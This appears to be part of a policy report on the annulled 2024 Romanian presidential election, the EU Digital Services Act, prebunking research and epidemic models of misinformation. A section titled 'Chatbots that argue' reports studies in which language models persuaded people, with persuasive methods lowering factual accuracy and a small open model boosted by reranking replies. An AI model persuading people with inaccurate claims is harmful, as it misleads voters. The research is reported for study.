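A second stream of money went through FameUp, an online marketplace where advertisers hire influencers. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes how it worked. An apparently fake company offered influencers about 400 lei (roughly €80) for every 20,000 followers to describe an ideal president, using hashtags such as #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and uprightness"). The script named no candidate. Commenters, some of them probably fake accounts, then wrote Georgescu's name under the videos. More than 100 influencers with about 8 million active followers in total took part, and most didn't know which candidate they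 were helping. Most of the videos weren't labelled as paid advertising.

The ministry saw the same pattern in a Russian campaign in Ukraine, where anonymous organizers on Telegram had also paid small influencers to follow a script. This resemblance doesn't show who sponsored the Romanian campaign, and neither does the use of techniques listed in the DISARM catalog.

AI played a small part, if any. *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) reports that the court blamed the opaque use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". Yet neither the Romanian Intelligence Service nor the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs mentioned AI in its note, and everything they described could have been done with cash, volunteers and a list of emoji. The nearest thing to AI was TikTok's recommendation system, which the campaign tried to exploit. The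 court's phrase has probably made the case sound more like a deepfake scandal than it was.

### What later inquiries found

VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reports that police arrested Peșchir in March 2025 and that prosecutors charged him with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, more than twice the sum TikTok had confirmed. He faces up to three years in prison. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) states that TikTok reported in April 2025 that it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanian audiences during 2024.

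The link to Russia has not become much clearer. BROD (2025), a Bulgarian-Romanian research group, connects some of the paid promotion to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a member of the governing coalition, and considers it a misuse of taxpayers' money. If that is right, Romanian public funds paid for part of a campaign that many people attributed to Moscow. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) also pointed to the lack of concrete evidence from the intelligence agencies.

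Some commentators overstated the evidence of foreign involvement and others understated it. PISM's *Constitutional Court Nullifies Romania's Presidential Election*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, describes the campaign as "possibly supported by Russia" but a few sentences later treats the case as proof of Russian interference. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion article, claims that the documents don't even suggest foreign funding, but the Romanian Intelligence Service reported that a South African company had emailed influencers offering €1,000 a video. The service also passed on TikTok's finding that a network tied to the Russian outlet Sputnik had targeted users in Romania and Moldova, though it didn't show that this network had worked for Georgescu.

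The authorities detected the operation late. According to the intelligence note, TikTok first reported a campaign to promote Georgescu in 2020 and judged it suspicious in 2021, but the defense council met only after he had won. The election authority acted earlier, on narrower grounds, when it ordered the removal of unmarked Georgescu campaign videos on November 20. TikTok received the request the next morning and confirmed almost 30 hours later that it had blocked the videos in Romania. The intelligence service later found that Romanians could still watch them on election day.

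### How the Act supervises moderation

The Digital Services Act leaves moderation to companies and has regulators supervise them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU population visits each month. These companies must identify and reduce "systemic risks" in the design and use of their services, including harm to elections, public security and public health. The Commission supervises how they carry out these duties, while national authorities supervise smaller services.

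Applied to Romania's hired influencers, the main duties would work roughly like this.

| Duty under the Act | What it could involve in such a case |
|---|---|
| Assess risks | Ask before the campaign whether sponsors could get around a ban on political ads by paying influencers |
| Reduce risks | Make influencers declare paid posts, and investigate sudden surges around one candidate |
| Undergo independent audits | Let an outside firm test how many paid posts carry a label |
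| Publish an archive of ads | Let a journalist look up who paid for a video |
| Offer a feed without profiling | Let users turn off the personalized recommendations that the campaign exploited |
| Open data to researchers | Let a university team count the accounts behind a hashtag |

This design protects speech better than a law against false statements would, because the Commission judges a company's systems rather than individual posts. But it gives companies a reason to remove too much, since a regulator is more likely to punish them for missing an operation than for silencing a candidate's supporters. The Act also requires companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose their measures.

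If the Commission suspects a breach, it asks for information, opens an investigation, issues a preliminary finding and then makes a decision. It can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. If the company ignores the decision, it faces penalties of up to 5 percent of daily turnover for each day of delay. A company can avoid a fine by making binding commitments to change. A ban is possible only in extreme cases, after a company refuses to remove illegal content and with a court involved.

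Researchers can ask for access to public material, such as posts and view counts, in a form they can analyze in bulk. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data for studies of systemic risk. Such access matters for accountability because outsiders could not check the figure of 25,000 accounts. The intelligence note cites complaints that TikTok's research tool provided less data than people could collect by copying public pages. During the rerun, Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* examined suspicious TikTok accounts linked to candidates. Georgescu, who wasn't on the ballot, led in likes, with almost 1.2 million to Simion's 746,000. The group cautioned that much of this engagement might be fake.

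Some national regulators remain weak. EU DisinfoLab reports that Spain's regulator lacked the powers to press platforms to act around the country's election on November 29, 2026. It also reports that unfounded claims of fraud made up a quarter of the disinformation fact-checkers debunked around the election.

### TikTok and X

The Commission opened its case over the Romanian election in December 2024, after reading classified documents from Bucharest. It is examining TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political ads and paid political content. On October 8, 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still requesting evidence and that other European elections might supply more. According to DailyBusiness.ro, he stressed that the Commission does not try to decide who should win. The Commission has not decided whether TikTok broke the law in Romania.

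The Commission has moved further on other complaints about TikTok. In November 2026 it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, which concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of the app's recommendations. A finding about compulsive viewing may lead TikTok to change the system that Georgescu's promoters exploited, but it won't settle what happened in November 2024.

The European Commission's first decision that a company had breached the Act was against X, which it fined €120 million in December 2025. It found that X sold its blue check mark to anyone who paid, although users could take the mark as proof of identity, that X's ad archive was inadequate, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. These failures help people who run influence operations by letting them buy credibility and making them harder to trace. The Commission did not rule on any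 particular post, and it left open a separate inquiry into X's handling of information manipulation. So far it has been readier to punish missing data and misleading design, which it can document, than a failure to protect an election, which would require it to establish what the platform should have noticed.

### The election guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), published seven months before the vote, covered most of what happened in Romania. They recommend that platforms let influencers declare political advertising and its sponsor, label that advertising prominently, and act against fake engagement, undisclosed paid messages and coordinated inauthentic accounts. They also advise platforms to have staff who know the local language and politics, and to start work one to six months before the election period. The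 supporters' Telegram channel opened in June 2024, more than five months before the vote. TikTok therefore had official advice to look for this kind of campaign, so the problem in Romania was not a gap in the guidance.

Under the guidelines, companies whose generative AI services can create deceptive material should make AI output detectable, for example with watermarks, and test their systems for election risks before release. They should also base answers about elections on official sources and warn users that the answers may be wrong. Companies whose services can spread such material should label deepfakes clearly, keep the labels on when users share them, and reduce the reach of AI content that misleads people about the voting process. Watermarks won't help much against operators who run downloaded models, because those operators can leave the watermarks out.

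The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to its *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2026). The Digital Services Act gives newly designated services four months before its strictest duties apply. OpenAI, which already publishes threat reports voluntarily, will then have to assess how ChatGPT could affect elections and submit to audits.

A platform can depart from the guidelines if it reduces the risks another way. Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that, in practice, companies that want to avoid an investigation would adopt the main recommendations in the draft version. It found these too vague and broad, and too relaxed about cooperation between platforms, civil society and public authorities. The criticism has some force, because the word "disinformation" in an official recommendation can push a company to demote lawful speech without an official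 order. The final version does recommend that platforms show that their moderation doesn't favor particular candidates.

On November 10, 2026, the Commission published a revised draft of its election guidelines, meant to deter manipulation, make recommendation systems safer, respond to newer AI and better protect candidates. People had until November 23 to comment (European Commission's *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). On December 2, EU DisinfoLab was still waiting for the final version, with France and Poland due to vote in 2027. Until it is published, the 2024 guidelines apply.

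### When a court may cancel a vote

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, when a court may annul an election. The Commission replied with its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Under its standard, clearly established facts must prove significant irregularities, and these must be serious enough that they may have changed the outcome. The Commission considered it too much to demand proof that the outcome did change. Some countries annul a vote if an effect on the outcome is possible, but Romania appears to be among those that require an effect to be more likely than not.

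The Venice Commission distinguished the content of online campaigns from their funding. Candidates' statements, including ones that opponents call disinformation, are mostly protected speech, and the Commission found it hard to see how such statements could justify an annulment. Success on social media does not break any rule either. Hidden funding, unmarked advertising and foreign interference can be grounds for annulment. A court that acts on its own initiative must set out its evidence and explain why it is convinced. The people affected must have a chance to respond, and the decision must not rest solely on classified intelligence, because nobody could verify it.

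The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian facts, but *Venice Commission*, by the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH, concludes that the annulment violated several of these standards. The court formally met the test on secrecy because Iohannis had published the notes. But the notes contain mainly conclusions, and the services and TikTok kept the underlying data. The evidence about money comes closest to the standard, since TikTok confirmed the payments and the candidate's declaration was public. But the court would still have needed to show that Georgescu's campaign was responsible for what Peșchir spent, or that a supporter's undeclared spending was enough to justify annulment.

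Georgescu complained that he had no opportunity to refute the accusations and no remedy afterward. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his application in February 2025 without examining the evidence, because the right to free elections in the European Convention covers the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president isn't part of the legislature. The court that annulled the election was therefore also the last to consider whether the annulment was justified. This is a serious failure of accountability, and it harmed millions of voters who had broken no rule.

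Defenders of the ruling can reply that every slower remedy would have come too late. The court ruled two days before the runoff. Prosecutors charged Peșchir only after the vote, and the Commission's case against TikTok was still open in October 2026. If Georgescu had won and taken office, removing him would have been harder, legally and politically. The Venice Commission accepts that a court may reopen a decision when new evidence appears, and that a possible foreign attack on a country's sovereignty can be a factor.

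That argument justifies stopping the runoff better than it justifies annulling the election without a hearing. The rerun took place five months later, and the court extended Iohannis's term to cover the gap. If Romanian law allowed a delay of that length, taking a few weeks to let the candidates and independent experts question the notes would have done little harm. The judges might still have annulled the vote, but they could have shown which allegations withstood that questioning.

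### Did the campaign change votes?

The Romanian Intelligence Service claimed that the TikTok campaign ensured Georgescu's victory. Its evidence is that his poll numbers rose as the campaign grew, and DFRLab also found spikes in Telegram and TikTok engagement before his rise. But popularity can cause engagement as well as result from it. The polls are also a poor measure of his rise, since his final result was more than double what a poll had shown three or four days earlier. They were probably missing many of his supporters all along.

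View counts are also weak evidence. BROD counted more than 700 million views between September 7 and December 6, but the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs reported that the surge into the hundreds of millions came after November 25, when the first round was over. Many of those viewers were presumably looking up the man who had just won that round. The ministry also said it had found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, which is difficult to reconcile with the intelligence service's report of 25,000 coordinated accounts.

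A modest effect could still have changed the result. The third-placed candidate had about 19 percent, so Georgescu would have missed the runoff if roughly one in six of his voters had stayed home. Fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a tiny effect on the other candidates could have changed his opponent. The court had a reasonable case if the test is only whether irregularities might have affected the outcome, but it had little evidence that they probably did. Simion's lead in the rerun suggests that many Romanians wanted a nationalist candidate anyway, although anger at the annulment may have added to his vote.

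The annulment alone puts the operation in Category Six of the Breakout Scale, but the scale doesn't measure persuasion. For better evidence of persuasion, vetted researchers could use the Digital Services Act to request TikTok's records of who watched which videos and when. They could then compare towns where many people saw the paid videos before November 24 with similar towns where few did.

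## Prebunking, or psychological inoculation

Prebunking tries to reach people before they vote, whereas the Romanian court intervened afterward. It warns them about a manipulation technique or a false claim and shows them a weakened example. A government or company can do this without account data or knowing who is behind an operation, and it makes no difference whether the operator uses ChatGPT or a model on their own computer. But the warning only helps if people remember it and apply it to the right posts.

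### McGuire's vaccine

The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 and called it inoculation. He tested it on college students using "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost nobody around them disputed, such as the benefit of brushing one's teeth. Because the students had never heard anyone attack these beliefs, they had no practice in defending them. McGuire gave them weak arguments against a truism along with rebuttals, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus, and this helped them resist a stronger attack later.

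A modern prebunk has two parts. The first warns people that someone will try to mislead them, which should make them feel threatened enough to pay attention. The second gives them a small, harmless dose of the manipulation and explains what is wrong with it.

A prebunk can target either a single claim or a technique. Against the fifty fake newspapers, the water board could tell residents that they may soon read about a hidden chemical and explain what its tests found, but it would have to know about the story before it spread. A video could instead teach residents to recognize scapegoating, or unfairly blaming one person or group for a complicated problem. That lesson would also apply to unforeseen stories, and the video's makers wouldn't have to decide what is true. But general lessons seem harder to remember. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against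 misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which prebunks of specific content had larger effects than prebunks of techniques.

Researchers like prebunking partly because corrections work imperfectly. Many people who saw a false story never see the correction, and the story can go on influencing those who do. Studies comparing prebunking with correction have had mixed results, though. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite one study in which correcting people afterward helped more and another in which warning them first helped more.

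### Ninety-second videos

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about 90 seconds, each about one manipulation technique. They used humorous, nonpolitical examples, including one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six randomized trials with 6,464 people, participants watched either one of these videos or a neutral one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of them manipulative.

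Psychologists usually report such results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. The average person who saw the video outscores 69 percent of those who didn't at d = 0.5, and 54 percent at d = 0.1. The videos improved people's ability to recognize a technique by a d of 0.28 to 0.68. The effect on what people said they would share was smaller, from 0.10 to 0.34, and for two of the five videos it could have been due to chance.

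The team then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads, and about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, YouTube showed 30 percent of the viewers a headline and asked which technique it used. One headline presented better schools and less street crime as the only two choices, a false dichotomy because a government can pursue both. Viewers did better than similar users who hadn't seen the ad, by at most 4.5 more correct answers per 100 people. The effect size (h = 0.09, a measure for comparing two percentages) fell just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worth caring about. Only about 4 percent of the viewers selected for the question answered it, and they may have been more attentive than the rest.

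Google, whose Jigsaw unit had worked on the videos, later ran much larger campaigns. One in Germany had more than 42 million views. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, a campaign with new videos on scapegoating, missing context and personal attacks reached over 120 million YouTube users. Google measured an average improvement of 1.53 percent on its own survey questions. If that means percentage points and holds for everyone the campaign reached, about 1.8 million more people could recognize a tactic when asked.

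*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the same videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over, three months after the vote. Effects ranged from about 0.08 to 0.38, and the 50-second versions worked more consistently than the 20-second ones. The study excluded everyone who failed an attention check, between 21 and 39 percent of respondents in each survey, so people half-watching an ad online probably learn less than the participants did. About 3 percent of those shown a prebunking video in the survey remembered seeing it or another from the campaign online, although the campaign had run in only five of the 12 countries.

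### How quickly it wears off

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 people to see how long the effects of prebunking last. They tested a text, a game and a video. The text in the first experiment warned people about a misleading petition that disputes the scientific consensus on climate change. In the game, *Bad News*, players learn six techniques by spreading invented misinformation. The video dealt with emotional language.

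| Prebunk | Effect at once (d) | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 |
| The same video, then a reminder of its content after 9 days | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.44 |

The paper's abstract says that video-based prebunking can remain effective for a month, but its discussion says that the effect lost significance within two weeks unless people saw a booster. Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation interventions decay rapidly without an immediate posttest*, offer a likely explanation. People who rated posts right after watching a video still did better than a control group 48 hours later (d = 0.42), but those who did not rate posts right away did no better than the control group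 (d = 0.01). The viewers in the month-long experiment had rated posts on the first day, so the test probably served as practice, which most people who see an advertisement do not get.

The booster experiment also bears on McGuire's theory, because remembering the lesson seems to matter more than feeling threatened. After 29 days, the effect was hardly larger with a second video that only reminded people of the threat than with no booster (0.26 against 0.23), while a video that went over the content again nearly doubled it. Maertens and colleagues caution that psychological inoculation protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster.

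### From quizzes to feeds

In nearly all these trials, researchers asked participants whether a post was manipulative, a prompt people don't get on social media. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) instead measured what people liked, shared and lingered on in a simulated feed. In the four experiments with the emotional-language inoculation video, 3,832 participants scrolled through part of the feed, saw either that video or a neutral one, and then kept scrolling.

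The video slightly reduced sharing of emotionally manipulative posts (d = 0.16), but only when every post in the feed came from earlier inoculation research on emotional language. When Wang and colleagues added posts that used other techniques, the effect on sharing disappeared. In two experiments with real tweets, they found practically no effect. Real tweets with strong emotional language aren't necessarily manipulative, so sharing them didn't always mean that viewers had failed to apply the lesson. But the simulated feed was an easier test than real life because nobody could skip the video.

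*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) tested prebunking video ads on X, targeting up to 967,640 accounts and comparing their posts with those of a control group. In the first of two campaigns, about 0.47 percent of the links in each group led to unreliable sites, so the video made no visible difference. The researchers attribute this to the platform's privacy rules, under which probably only about 7.5 percent of the targeted accounts saw an ad. If the video had cut angry posts by a tenth among people who saw it, the average for the whole group would have dropped by less than 1 percent, which is easy to miss among millions of tweets. The researchers also showed that they could have produced significant results, some in opposite directions, by comparing different numbers of hours before and after the campaign. Field studies that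 report a single time window without having chosen it in advance therefore warrant caution.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A person can catch more fakes by getting better at telling real from fake or by distrusting everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that trials of inoculation games confused the two. They used signal detection theory, which measures each separately.

Suppose that before training, people flag 60 percent of fake items and wrongly flag 30 percent of true ones. After training, they flag 70 percent of the fakes and 40 percent of the true items. Their ability to tell fake items from true ones, measured by d′, has not changed. d′ equals z(fakes flagged) minus z(true items flagged), where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. Fifty percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 30 percent becomes −0.52. d′ is therefore 0.25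 + 0.52 before training and 0.52 + 0.25 after it, or about 0.78 both times.

| | Fakes flagged | True items wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After training, if people only become more suspicious | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After training, if people become better judges | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

If 10 of every 100 items in someone's feed are fake, the extra suspicion from prebunking leads them to catch one more fake but also to reject nine more true stories, which is a bad result for a defender who cares about detection.

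Subtracting the percentage of true items flagged from the percentage of fakes flagged doesn't solve the problem, as Higham has pointed out in later work. If a very trusting reader goes from flagging 19 percent of fakes and 5 percent of true items to flagging 60 and 30 percent, the gap grows from 14 points to 30, but d′ stays at 0.78.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games had not improved players' ability to tell them apart. Instead, players rated all news as more likely to be false. One well-known trial, *Good News about Bad News*, had found a substantial effect on how people rated fake items (d = 0.60). When four other teams repeated it with more true tweets, players' belief in the true tweets fell as much, or almost as much, as their belief in the fake ones. *Re-examining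 the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) also found no improvement in people's ability to tell true from fake Indian headlines, although an earlier Indian study had reported some.

The proponents replied with a larger analysis using the same theory, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, found this fairly persuasive but noted that all the data came from the proponents' own experiments. If their fake posts shared an unrealistic giveaway, all 33 experiments would have the same flaw, and participants would have learned to spot something rare in real posts. He also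 cites an independent experiment from 2024 in which such training increased skepticism but not discrimination.

The evidence is stronger for the videos than for the games. Biddlestone and colleagues found that none of the videos changed how manipulative viewers considered harmless posts. Results for the games depend a good deal on who ran the study, and a joint trial using posts chosen by neither side would help settle the disagreement. The games may also be fixable. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, by Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, reports better discernment when players get feedback on their answers.

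Extra suspicion matters because people are already slightly too suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, collected 303 results from 67 papers and 40 countries. In 298 of them, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, usually by a wide margin. But in 203 they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. An influence operation that aims to make people doubt everything would benefit from training that also made them doubt everything.

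### Facts about elections

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested warnings about claims of election fraud. About 3,760 Americans took part in their first experiment, shortly before the 2022 midterms. One group read a warning that they might see false claims, followed by an explanation of how officials keep elections secure. Another read statements from Republican judges and officials who had rejected Donald Trump's fraud claims, and a third read something unrelated.

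In the control group, which read something unrelated, 71.8 percent said Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020. The prebunk raised this to 75.4 percent and the Republican statements to 76.1 percent. Among Republicans, the prebunk raised it from 32.5 to 38.5 percent and the statements to 43.8 percent. The prebunk's effects lasted somewhat longer than those of the statements, and about a month later its readers still thought fraud had been rarer in 2020 than the control group did.

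The second experiment had 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. It took place in February 2023, weeks after Jair Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Brazil's Congress. The prebunk raised the share of people confident in the 2022 result from 56.6 to 63.4 percent, and on most measures it had larger effects than statements from Bolsonaro's allies.

In the third experiment, Carey and colleagues removed the warning from some of the American prebunks, leaving only the facts. Belief in false statements about elections was 19.5 percent among people who read neither version, 12.3 percent among those who read the version with the warning and 10.6 percent among those who read only the facts. For Republicans the figures were 41.3, 24.4 and 19.7 percent. Both versions had a small effect on overall confidence in elections. Carey and colleagues concluded that the new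 information produced the reduction in false beliefs, and that the warning might even have put off some Republicans. Fogarty says in the Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people who hear they might be misled "can become more skeptical of the message itself".

The result counts against the vaccine comparison, since the threat is supposed to trigger the defense. It also fits a broader shift in political psychology. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes how researchers long doubted that facts could change people's views on contested subjects, while recent experiments mostly show that they do.

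### Chatbots that argue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

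Conversations with the most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points compared with people who had no such conversation. An earlier version shifted views by roughly 10 points in conversation and roughly 7 with a 200-word message. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained, or about 4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight ways of instructing the models. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and giving the model personal details about the user added less than one point. The methods that made the models more persuasive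 also made their claims less accurate.

Operators don't need a leading model to run a persuasive chatbot. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade a person most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. An operator could run a similar system on a laptop.

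As in other laboratory studies of AI persuasion, the participants had agreed to take part, and real operations may not get people to talk for nine minutes. But the models have improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports the finding in its title and cites work in which AI also persuaded people to take political action.

Technique videos seem to be poor preparation for this kind of persuasion. A chatbot that calmly offers 25 checkable claims, some of them false, doesn't need any of the tactics shown in Google's videos. A warning that AI may invent statistics would be more relevant, but none of the prebunking trials above tested one against a persuasive chatbot. To do so, researchers could give half the participants the warning and then have everyone talk to either an honest model or a misleading one. If the warned group also dismissed the honest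 model, the warning would have taught them to distrust chatbots in general rather than to judge their claims.

AI-led correction has better evidence behind it, but for beliefs people already hold. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and others in which conversations with AI lastingly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment doesn't show whether one chatbot can undo a belief that another has just planted. Correction also depends on the AI being accurate, and in a 2025 test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which Stafford reports, 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Newer models may do better, but AI tools from Google and Microsoft were still repeating the false story about James Talarico in October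 2026.

### Who writes the warning

Unlike people in the survey experiments, the YouTube viewers had not agreed to take part, although an educational advertisement is less intrusive than most. The experiment on X raises a harder question about how its audience was chosen. The team found accounts that had at least once posted something a volunteer fact-checking program classed as misinformation, then collected the names of their recent followers. The people targeted were therefore followers of users who had shared misinformation, although the paper describes them as having shared it themselves. A reporter who followed one of these accounts for work could have been on the list. The harm was small, since the researchers only showed people a 30-second video, and publishing their disappointing results in full was good accountability. Still, a ministry that compiled the same list would be monitoring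 citizens because of whom they follow.

Prebunking campaigns are harder to check than academic trials. Outsiders can download the data from many of the experiments, but the figure for the 2024 European campaign comes from Google's own surveys. If a prebunk led readers to reject a publisher's accurate story, the publisher would probably never learn why and would have nobody to complain to.

State authorship creates a conflict of interest. The American prebunk used material from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps secure elections, and the Brazilian one used material from the court that runs them. Each institution told citizens in advance that criticism of its own work would be false. The claims of widespread fraud were false, but an agency with a real failure to hide could use the same method. Distrust of the author may also weaken the message.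 *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024), written partly by European Commission researchers, reports experiments on that question in four EU countries.

Choosing the examples is also a political act. A campaign that uses invented, humorous examples doesn't accuse any party, but it may not prepare people for real propaganda. Real examples probably teach more, but the campaign has to decide whose propaganda to show, and taking them all from one party would amount to advertising against that party. Even a list of techniques that names no party is slanted against people with a genuine grievance, because they often use emotional language and blame someone. For example, a resident whose child is ill may write an angry post about the water board, and viewers of a video on emotional manipulation might mistake it for manipulation.

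A water board that is hiding a contaminated well could warn residents about false rumors in the same words as an honest one. Residents could tell which kind of board they had only if it also published its test results and let an independent laboratory repeat the tests. If the American experiment is a guide, publishing the results alone might do more good than publishing them with the warning.

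## Epidemic models and infodemic management

Someone who has learned to ignore a false story also stops passing it on, so a warning can protect people who never received it. Vaccination protects unvaccinated people in a similar way, and epidemiologists can calculate how many people must be immune before a disease dies out. Some researchers apply the same calculation to rumors. Health agencies have borrowed from epidemiology more loosely in what the World Health Organization (WHO) calls infodemic management.

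### From patients to sharers

The basic epidemic model divides a population of N people into three groups and has an equation for the daily change in each.

| Group | In an epidemic | On a platform | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (S) | Can still catch the disease | Might share the claim but hasn't yet | dS/dt = −βSI/N |
| Infected (I) | Have it and can pass it on | Are posting the claim | dI/dt = βSI/N − γI |
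| Recovered (R) | Are immune | Have lost interest in the claim | dR/dt = γI |

β is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone were susceptible. Since only a fraction S/N still is, the actual number is βS/N. γ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. Multiplying β by 1/γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is how many people one case infects in a population without immunity. If a sharer gets 0.3 people a day to post a claim and keeps posting for nine days, R0 is 2.7.

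The infected group grows only while βS/N exceeds γ, or equivalently while S/N exceeds 1/R0. For a claim with an R0 of 2.7, the group shrinks once fewer than 37 percent of people are susceptible. Preventing an outbreak altogether requires protecting at least 1 − 1/R0 of the population beforehand, in this case 63 percent.

### Three attempts to measure R0

The figure of 2.7 comes from Kauk, Kreysa and Schweinberger (2021), in *Understanding and countering the spread of conspiracy theories in social networks*. They studied the claim that 5G phone networks caused or worsened COVID-19. Attacks on more than 70 phone masts in the United Kingdom followed the claim. They counted 5,611 uses of ten hashtags on Twitter between January and August 2020. Their model reproduced the general rise and fall in use, but not the height of the April peak or the smaller bursts that followed. The count also included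 posts that mocked the theory.

Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, fitted a similar model to COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter and found a β of 0.204 and a γ of 0.139, which gives an R0 of about 1.5. They object that the plain model predicts much wider spread than actually occurs. At their fitted rates, it predicts that about 56 percent of susceptible people would eventually share the claim. Letting β vary with the mood, popularity and length of posts reduced the error by 5.5 percent, but made little difference on a set of health forum discussions, where these features hardly changed from day to day.

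The largest of the three studies, *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* (Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2020), collected more than 8 million posts and comments from the first 45 days of 2020. It treated anyone who had posted about COVID-19, accurately or not, as infected, so it doesn't measure false claims. It estimated R0 twice, once with a simple growth curve and once with the model above.

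| Platform | R0 from the growth curve | R0 from the epidemic model | Share to protect, by each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 | 30–34% or 55–60% |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 | 31–34% or 58–64% |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 | 36–41% or 69–71% |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 | 39–51% or 75–80% |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 | 50–62% or over 99% |

Both columns describe the same posts, so a health agency planning a campaign on Twitter could conclude that it needs to protect either two-fifths or four-fifths of users, depending on which column it uses. The Instagram figure is far higher than that of any known disease. Cinelli and colleagues attribute it to a sudden jump in new posters, which a smooth curve can't fit.

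They also found that posts linking to reliable news outlets and posts linking to questionable ones grew at the same pace on each platform. A high R0 therefore indicates that people want to talk about a subject, but not whether their posts are true.

### A warning that works one time in five

If a prebunking campaign protects a fraction E of the people it reaches, it stops an outbreak when its coverage multiplied by E is at least 1 − 1/R0. The campaign therefore needs to reach at least (1 − 1/R0)/E of the population.

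| R0 | Share to protect | Coverage if E = 0.9 | Coverage if E = 0.5 | Coverage if E = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 1.25 | 20% | 22% | 40% | 100% |
| 1.47 | 32% | 35% | 64% | Impossible |
| 2.7 | 63% | 70% | Impossible | Impossible |

At E = 0.2, even a warning that reached everyone would stop only claims with an R0 below 1.25, and all the estimates above are higher. Nobody has measured E directly, but 0.2 isn't an especially pessimistic guess. The best result Wang and colleagues got in their simulated feeds (d = 0.16) is equivalent to roughly a fifth fewer shares for a post that one in five viewers would otherwise have shared.

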